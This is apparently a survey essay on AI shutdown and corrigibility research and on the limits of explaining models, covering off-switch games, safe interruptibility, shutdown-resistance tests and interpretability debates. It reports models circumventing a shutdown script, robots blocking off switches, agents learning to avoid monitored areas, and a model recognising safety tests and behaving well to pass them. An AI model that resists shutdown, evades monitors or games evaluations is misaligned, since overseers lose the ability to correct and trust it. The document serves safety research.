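Suppose a factory robot maximises its expected score, and expects 100 points from working and none from being off. It will then block its off button if it can, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. If the designer awards it 150 points for shutting down, it will press the button itself. If the award is exactly 100 points, it is indifferent between working and shutting down. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this indifference is the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

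Indifference is fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that a robot might find another use for the button's parts. If that use is worth even one point, the indifferent robot will dismantle the button.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that has an incentive to keep its off switch, because it aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

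Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 to her, the robot considers both equally likely, and she knows which it is. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the robot defers to her, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.5 − e, and the advantage disappears when she is no better than a coin toss. If the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, its gain from deferring is

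1 − p − e.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human never errs | Human errs 5% of the time | Human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

So the robot gains by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong. This is sensible when the robot's confidence is justified. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But it also means the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what people want.

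Designers could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot then waits more readily but produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

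### A robot with a faulty model

The robot also has to start from a correct model of what people might want. In Carey's counterexample, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, which are equally likely. The human knows which value is right and advises the robot. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

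The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no advice can change its choice. In 5% of cases the fault coincides with a real loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Even with the best advice, the average is about −1. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it either. In the off-switch game, this robot would have p = 1.

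Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This earns 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The improvement disappears if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the shutdown button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a robot designed to defer to a human shuts down when it should if, among other things, it knows what the human has observed and she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong. Carey therefore prefers a guarantee that depends on one small, verified module to one that depends on a correct model of everything people value. This seems right, though someone still has to stop the rest of the system from bypassing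 the module.

### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also teach a system the wrong lesson, which is to avoid the places where people interrupt it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points on a short route past a staircase and 6 on a longer one. Half the time, staff stop it at the staircase and send it back, and it earns nothing. If it learns from the points it receives, it values the short route at 5 and takes the longer one.

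Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 how to prevent this. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, already has this property. It estimates the value of an action as

reward now + γ × (value of the best next action),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The formula uses the best next action even if staff forced the robot to take another, so the short route keeps its value of 10. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually took next. It isn't safely interruptible as it stands, but a small change makes it so. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised learner with unlimited computing power.

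The proofs limit how often people may interrupt, since the agent still has to try everything enough times to learn. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies Q-learning's behaviour as a form of ignorance, because the agent acts as if nobody will ever change its policy. This protects the learning process, but it doesn't mean the best policy leaves the switch alone. If blocking the switch earns more reward, Q-learning can learn to block it. The result for Q-learning also doesn't carry over to the methods developers commonly use to train language models, which learn from the actions taken, as Sarsa does.

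### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has generalised the difficulty with utility maximisers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, which assumes that an agent has preferences that are consistent in several standard ways, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

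The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, and Thornley proposes to build one. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music still can't after a pound is added to the doctor's salary. Likewise, an agent that can't rank a long run against a short one has no reason to give up anything for a longer run, or to dismantle the button for one point.

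Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train for this with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen. The agent does best by varying the length at random and working well within whichever length it gets. They measure the two habits separately:

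- **Neutrality** measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, in bits. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47.
- **Usefulness** is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it ended up with.

Simple agents that collect coins on a small grid learned both. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. They report that training cut the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which accepting the loss was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen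 and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

The training clearly carried over to the new setting. But developers usually let a language model choose at random according to its probabilities, and Qwen would then still pay to influence its shutdown in almost a third of cases, which is far too often for a safety guarantee.

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. Suppose a long run earns 100 coins and a short run earns 1. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral one chooses each equally often and averages 50.5. Both get the top score for usefulness because the measure compares only runs of the same length. The loss matters less if staff decide when the system stops, since the agent then doesn't choose the length, and more in jobs where a good worker would ask for extra time.

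His other objection is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent may also care about respecting what people want. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the food it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Carey's faulty robot receives the same evidence and ignores it, so the point about evidence fails in that case. The point about respect assumes that training has already produced it, and only tests can show whether it has.

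### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for corrigibility because the alternative is difficult. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are rational and have unlimited computing power, but they may start with different beliefs.

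Even so, in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε). Doubling the number of values doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Under further assumptions about how they communicate, the minimum is also proportional to D, the number of situations they must distinguish. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a billion situations. For agents with limited computing power, the work required can grow exponentially with D if rare events matter.

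Nayebi concludes that nobody can align a system with all human values, and that developers should pick a small set. But the bounds describe the worst case, and real values overlap a great deal. Someone who learns that people dislike being hit doesn't have to ask again in every new place. The difficulty also grows only in proportion to the number of values, so most of it comes from D. Corrigibility doesn't remove this difficulty, because a system must still recognise a disabled off switch in every situation. Nayebi proposes concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

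### Five objectives in order

Nayebi's small set consists of five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and every irreversible action gets the full penalty. Acting without approval loses the agent 14 points, because the first score falls from +1 to −1. It could regain at most 13 through lying, side effects and the task combined. It could gain no points from the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch intact.

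Nayebi proves that in a single round of an extended off-switch game, the best policy for this agent always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, however poor the human's judgement. This improves on the original game, in which the robot stops deferring to someone who errs too often. But an agent that always waits needs approval for every action, and Carey had objected that a similar rule defeats the purpose of giving a machine autonomy. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible system can be harmful on balance. To rule this out, he assumes that the human stops the system whenever she judges that its action would do more harm than good.

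He also proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares's demands, under assumptions that include the agent being able to replace its reward with a larger one. His own agent also maximises a single number, but it avoids the problem because that number is a weighted sum that directly rewards waiting, and the designers fix the weights. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described agents that meet all five demands, and a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than one would like.

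### Errors over many steps

A trained system only approximates these objectives. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure in one round is at most C × ε, where ε combines the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so an ε of 0.005 allows failure in up to about 1.2% of rounds. However, the bound uses the largest error in the scores over all possible histories, and tests on a sample measure only typical errors.

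The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It requires the gaps between the weights to exceed anything the agent could gain later, which is possible only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.09. The agent must therefore value a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point now. A failure in a late round then hardly affects the total score, so a nearly perfect total says very little about late rounds. To allow for this, the bound multiplies the error by

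1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where T is the number of rounds. For ten rounds this factor is more than 2.5 billion. The bound rises only in proportion to the error, as Nayebi emphasises, but it rises exponentially with the length of the task.

A second bound concerns the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a failure, the theorem allows a probability of up to 99% that the loss exceeds one half. The two bounds guarantee almost nothing for an agent that takes thousands of steps, though neither shows that the agent would fail. Developers could get a better guarantee by building an agent that considers only the current round, since its failure probabilities would simply add up, but they would have to leave long-term planning to someone else.

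### Checking an agent that someone has altered

All this assumes that nobody changes the objectives. If an attacker might have rewritten the agent, no procedure can decide in every case whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi proves this with much the same argument used for the HaltHarm result, and adds that oversight methods such as debate between AI systems don't make the question decidable.

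He therefore limits the check to a fixed number of steps, and claims that a fast randomised procedure can then decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This claim is too strong as stated, because an agent could draw a random 100-bit string and disable its switch only if the string solves a particular logical puzzle. Deciding whether the probability is zero would then mean deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. A fast check can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, as repeated tests do.

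### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models accept shutdown. Thorstad describes the most thorough study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs.

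An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining to them exactly how to shut down.

Thorstad takes this to suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that none of the tasks involved serious harm. He is probably right about the cause. But an overseer in an emergency may not have time to word a request carefully, so a corrigible system should also respond to a hurried, ambiguous one. These models date from 2025, and newer ones need their own tests.

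The off-switch game predicts, more specifically, that a model will defer less when its overseer seems less reliable. Testers could give a model different figures for how often its overseer is wrong and record how often it asks before acting. If it stops asking once the overseer seems less reliable than its own judgement, its deference depends on confidence, and Carey's problem applies. Testers could check for that problem directly by training a copy of the model with a deliberate error in its reward and then telling it to stop.

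To test safe interruptibility, developers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and interrupt only one. If the interrupted copy later avoided tools or files that staff monitor, the training would have taught it to evade staff. For Thornley's proposal, the natural next step is to repeat the test in which agents can give up reward to influence when they are shut down, this time using agents that do real work and would benefit from more time to finish it.

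Nayebi suggests a measurement for each of his objectives, such as the probability that a model stops when told to, and its accuracy on questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. He says the measures of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens but need richer data for agents that work for hours. Testers could count violations in tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If the rate per step stayed constant, developers could work out how long an agent may safely run between checks, which they can't work out from his theorem.

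## The view that an explanation may be approximate if its error is known

An explanation of what a system does can help people decide when to switch it off, but an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Yampolskiy concludes from this, partly through his argument about compression, that explanation fails for some decisions. Other researchers accept losing some information as long as they can say how much.

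### The least error and the least complexity

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes this trade-off. It treats a system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and that people can understand. The complexity of g, K(g), is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Changing the programming language shifts this length by at most a fixed amount. The error of g can be either its average error over the inputs the system receives or its largest error on any input.

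Rao then defines two quantities:

- ε_f(k) is the least error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve.
- κ_f(δ) is the least complexity that an explanation needs to keep its error at or below δ.

No explanation can satisfy a regulator who asks for at most k bits and an error of at most δ if k is below κ_f(δ).

No program can work out K(g) for every g, so nobody can calculate these quantities in general. But any explanation puts an upper limit on them. Suppose a flow chart of five yes-or-no questions agrees with a lender's network on 90% of applicants, and a flow chart of 50 questions agrees on 97%. Then the least error is at most 10% at the shorter length and 3% at the longer, though a better explanation of the same length might exist.

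Rao's central theorem says that an explanation simpler than the system must differ from it somewhere. The proof takes two lines:

1. If g and f agree on every input, the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g).
2. So if K(g) < K(f), they disagree on at least one input.

The theorem doesn't specify how often the explanation and the system disagree or by how much, so they could disagree on only one input in a trillion. K(f) measures the complexity of the system's behaviour, not its size. For example, a network with thousands of weights that has learned to output the larger of two numbers has a perfect one-line explanation.

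Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof shows only that if a system is too complex for people to understand in full, any understandable explanation of it has an error above zero. The average error may still be tiny. Rao also suggests that regulators state both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, and permit less error for riskier uses. This suggestion doesn't depend on the stronger claim that the error can't be negligible.

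Any short explanation of some systems must have a large error. A random yes-or-no function of n bits is a table of 2^n coin flips. Rao claims that almost any explanation appreciably shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. This is too strong. An explanation could contain 60% of the table and give "no" for the rest, and it would be wrong only about 20% of the time. The claim holds for explanations up to about 19% of the table's length. Trained systems, however, are far from random.

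Knowing the error also partly answers Brcic and Yampolskiy's question about the worst-case gap, which is how much harmful behaviour an acceptable explanation can hide. Suppose a lender's system scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the explanation is within 0.1 of the true score for every applicant. If the explanation gives two applicants the same score, their true scores can differ by at most 0.2, whatever their postcodes. A small average error protects people much less. An explanation that matches 99.9% of a million decisions is wrong about 1,000 of them, which could all be refusals in one postcode.

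The rule of three makes it easy to bound the average error using a random sample of applicants. Bounding the largest error requires either a proof or an assumption about how the system behaves between tested inputs.

### What detail costs

One such assumption is that the output changes gradually. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. We can then explain the system to within 0.1 by dividing each input's range into five intervals of width 0.2 and stating the output at the centre of each resulting cell. This works because no point in a cell differs from the centre by more than 0.1 in any input.

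A system with one input needs 5 numbers, one with two inputs needs 25, and one with ten needs 5^10, or about 9.8 million. Rao measures distance in a straight line, which requires smaller cells: 64 for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. Halving the permitted error for ten inputs multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

A particular system may have a much shorter explanation than the grid. If the output is the average of the ten inputs, a one-line formula describes it exactly. Rao gives a lower bound and says it confirms that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the bound grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, it is roughly 33 bits, ignoring constants.

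A different argument does show that some systems need very long explanations. Dividing each of the ten ranges into four equal parts gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells. In each cell, the output can either rise to 0.125 at the centre or dip to −0.125, returning to zero at the edges. This gives 2^1,048,576 possible functions, all within the slope limit. Any two of them differ by 0.25 at the centre of at least one cell, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and at least one of those explanations must be more than a million bits long.

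The exponent may be smaller for real data. Rao shows that it depends on the region where the data lie, so 1,000 measurements that vary in only ten independent ways need an explanation about as complex as ten inputs would. But the guarantee on the explanation's error then doesn't cover inputs outside that region, which distribution shift can produce.

Explaining a single decision also takes fewer numbers, because the explanation only has to cover similar inputs. If every input may move by up to 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.1, and one number is enough whether there are two inputs or a thousand. This advantage shrinks quickly as the neighbourhood grows. If the inputs may move by up to 0.2, the grid needs two cells along each input's axis, or 1,024 numbers for ten inputs. Rao claims that the complexity of a local explanation rises only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. But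 the proof leaves out the bits needed to store a separate value for each cell, so it holds only where a single value covers the whole neighbourhood.

A single number doesn't explain much. If the slope also changes slowly, a formula with a constant and one weight per input stays accurate over a wider range of inputs, and it needs only 11 numbers for ten inputs. An applicant can use such a formula to see which changes would help her, but a regulator can't use it to see how the lender treats applicants very different from her.

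### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from a reference output, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Another method, Integrated Gradients, moves gradually from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each input's contribution along the way. Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs. They are also linear, meaning the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

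*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any complete and linear feature attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks.

A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender's model looks only at income, and gives an applicant on £30,000 a 40% chance of approval and an applicant on £40,000 a 60% chance. If the first applicant is the reference, a complete method has to score the second applicant's income at +20 points. She wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, but the score is +20 whether the model's curve is still rising at £40,000 or peaked at £38,000 and is now falling. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models with many inputs.

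The theorem allows the scores to work for some models. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the scores show exactly how each input affects the output. But a user who has only the scores can't tell whether the model has this form.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then testing the model directly. They report that repeated runs of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. To find out whether another £1,000 would help, for example, the lender can run the model with an income of £41,000. But each new question needs its own runs, and a question about every combination of ten inputs would again require the full grid of runs.

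Scores can also mislead people about the world even when they describe the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give weight to inputs with no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose reported income is salary plus a one-off bonus, and the bonus is unrelated to whether people repay. A good model will subtract the bonus to recover the salary, so the bonus gets a nonzero score. The score is accurate because the model does use the bonus, but someone who reads it as a fact about borrowers will wrongly conclude that people with bonuses are bad risks.

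### Rankings of correlated inputs

A ranking by importance asks for less than exact scores, but correlated inputs cause trouble here too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three demands on a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it stays the same when somebody retrains the model from a different random starting point.
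- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. For example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated among borrowers, so either can partly stand in for the other. Some training runs therefore produce a model that relies more on income, and others produce one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say income above the ratio. To be stable, it has to keep that order for every model, which makes it unfaithful to the models that rely more on the ratio.

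The proof is correct, but its premises already contain most of its conclusion. Two models that rely on different inputs ought to have different explanations, so it matters little that a single ranking can't be faithful to both. The theorem matters when people treat one model's ranking as a general fact. Caraker and colleagues warn in particular about audits that use SHAP to check whether a lender relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic, because the verdict may depend on the random seed used in training.

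Instability of this kind seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Signal or noise?*, a separate study of networks that classify heart recordings, reports that attributions from networks trained on the same data with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for boosted decision trees, which are models that add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), gives the ratio between the importance of two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives 5.3, but the ratios they measured were between 1.3 and 2.5. They had a computer check their proofs, which is good evidence for the logic of the central theorem but doesn't make the formula's assumptions realistic.

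They conclude that only two families of methods remain. The first explains one model at a time. Its explanations are faithful and rank every pair of inputs, but the order of correlated inputs can flip up to half the time after retraining. The second averages the scores of many separately trained models. Its rankings are stable but incomplete, because inputs that matter equally on average are tied.

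Their own method, DASH, belongs to the second family and averages SHAP scores. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated pairs changed order from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The number of models required for a flip rate of 5% is about

2.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the average difference in importance between two inputs and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was only about 0.15σ and the formula gives 120.

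However, an average over 25 models doesn't explain the particular model used to refuse an applicant. Caraker and colleagues suggest that people who need an explanation of one model should get that model's own scores, with a warning that the scores are unstable.

Some methods report probabilities, intervals or sets, so the claim that no other methods remain is too broad. For example, a lender could say that income ranks between first and third in importance. Methods could also score inputs in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but scores for groups can. A lender could then give "income and debts" one score without saying which mattered more.

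### Proofs built from explanations

So far, an explanation has counted as accurate if it predicts a system's outputs, even if the system computes them differently. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a network by the computations that its internal parts perform. Such explanations are often hard to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test one by using it to prove something about the network.

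Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much attention each number gets. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. The researchers examined the weights and found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 12 times as much as a 38.

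Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number b from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that b is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, which they measure roughly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and by its tightness, meaning how close b comes to the true accuracy. They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. They also validated the approach on another 604 models that handled sequences of other lengths.

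| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first strategy needs no understanding of the model. The second relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third uses everything that Gross and colleagues know about the head, but its guarantee is much weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything their account doesn't cover. Without one of the approximations based on that account,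 a proof of about the same length guarantees only 35%.

A computer can easily do 34 million operations, but the shorter proofs would matter for larger models. The second proof's length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the third's grows roughly with the square. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cube is 125 trillion and the square is 2.5 billion.

The results also suggest that better explanations give better bounds. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This approximation is closer to the truth for some of the 151 models than for others, and the proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for the models where it was closer. Even for the proof strategy that showed this relationship most clearly, the quality of the approximation accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bound.

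This is a laborious way to find out how accurate a model is. Running one of these models on 10,000 random sequences would measure its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A guarantee of 95.3% also allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 sequences and doesn't identify them. Someone worried about a failure that occurs once in a million uses would learn nothing from it.

The method is more useful for grading explanations, because a wrong account of the network is unlikely to support a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this purpose. Researchers can find an explanation by any method, convert it into a proof, and use the proof to assess the explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Research groups can then compare rival accounts of the same network numerically, which is difficult with diagrams and descriptions.

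### Estimates in place of proofs

The main obstacle to longer and more useful proofs is noise, which Gross and colleagues use to mean the small unexplained effects inside a network. Suppose ten parts of a network each have an unexplained effect of 0.1 in one direction or the other. A proof has to allow for all ten acting in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the directions are independent and equally likely, the total is typically about 0.3. In a deep network, these worst cases also build up from layer to layer.

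This happened even in the one-layer models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the largest error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude bigger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why these errors don't accumulate. If so, further interpretability research will not produce a compact proof in those cases.

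They suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". The idea comes from a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs. A heuristic explanation supports an estimate instead of a proof. One first presumes that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate when somebody points out a connection between them.

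For example, suppose two parts of a network are each active on 10% of inputs, and the output is harmful when both are active. These facts alone prove only that the rate of harmful outputs is between 0 and 10%. The heuristic estimate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If a researcher then discovers that both parts respond to the same word, the estimate rises, perhaps to nearly 10%. If she discovers that one part suppresses the other, it falls towards zero. The explanation consists of the connections found so far.

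An estimate like this can be too high or too low, and it comes with no bound on the error. Someone who mentions only the connections that lower the estimate can make a dangerous system look safe, whereas leaving facts out of a valid proof can only weaken its conclusion. For models small enough to run on every input, researchers can compare the estimates with the true rates. For larger models, they can check whether the estimate stabilizes as they add connections, although this wouldn't reveal a connection that everybody has missed.

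Wu and Hilton tested a method based on a similar idea, activation extrapolation, on rare outputs. It did worse than importance sampling, which needs no explanation of how the model works.

Both kinds of research have had to work with very small models. Wu and Hilton's models had at most four layers, while those of Gross and colleagues had one layer and no multilayer perceptrons, which make up much of an ordinary language model. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers on compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Neither kind of research has yet given developers a usable error figure for an explanation of a commercial language model. Developers who want one today have to compare the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on a sample of inputs, which gives an average error but not the worst-case error.

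## The view that an explanation need only serve a stated task

A user who knows that an explanation is 97% accurate still doesn't know whether it is good enough for her purpose. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how much it helps with a specific task, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. They compare how well people or programs do the task with and without the explanation, and call the difference uplift. An explanation can omit most of what a system does and still provide uplift, so on this view completeness is the wrong aim.

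### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025, makes this case most fully. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda, they had the more modest hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, provided developers filled the gaps with other methods.

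The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern and reran the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood little of how the model worked, but enough to learn that the 0% was misleading. The 8% may not be exact either, because subtracting the pattern can have side effects that are hard to rule out.

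The team also cites as evidence its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. These break a network's internal activity down into features that people can try to label, with only a few active at a time. The team measured progress largely by how much information the breakdown lost. The loss fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be, or what people could do with an explanation once it got there. A regulator who sets a maximum error for explanations, as Rao suggests, would face the same questions.

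The researchers learned more from trying to use the features. They had expected a classifier built from the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally didn't. The features did help people notice things they hadn't thought to look for, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as identifying hidden goals in future systems, and picks a task on today's models as a proxy for it. They use a task only if success would convince them that they had made progress toward the goal. They first try the methods that take the least effort. For example, they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that its resistance to shutdown came from unclear instructions, without having to look inside the model.

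A stand-in can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on examples in which models write "I should lie now" but miss every model that lies without writing this.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment yields a little information and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

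He also argues that future systems will differ from present ones, and that nobody can tell when a safety method will stop working without knowing why it works. Someone who understands why has a better chance of applying the method to a new system, or at least of foreseeing its failure.

Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, and thinks they have it. In one kind of test, they identify a circuit, the set of parts they believe produces a behaviour. They then replace the activity of every other part with its average value and see whether the behaviour persists. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they do this in new models that they train to have simple circuits, not in existing ones. Gao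 also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argues that even being certain of the answer to one question would require an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter then asks how the aim of ambitious researchers differs from the pragmatic one if they settle for answers that are fairly robust.

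Potts is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them as closed, deterministic systems. This is only partly right, because people designed the training process but not the weights it produced. Researchers can, however, inspect every part of a network and repeat an experiment exactly, and biologists can do neither.

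Google DeepMind's team wants work that pays off within about ten years. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, just as Newton and Darwin could not have. That is probably true, but it doesn't help in choosing between research projects, most of which won't lead to a breakthrough.

The disagreement is partly about how the field should divide its time. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and would welcome a complicated method that beat simple ones on a useful task. But a developer who has to decide about a release next month can only use methods that already exist. So it matters how well those methods work, and whether the tests researchers construct measure this correctly.

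### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and another team tries to discover it. Since the first team knows the answer, scoring is easy.

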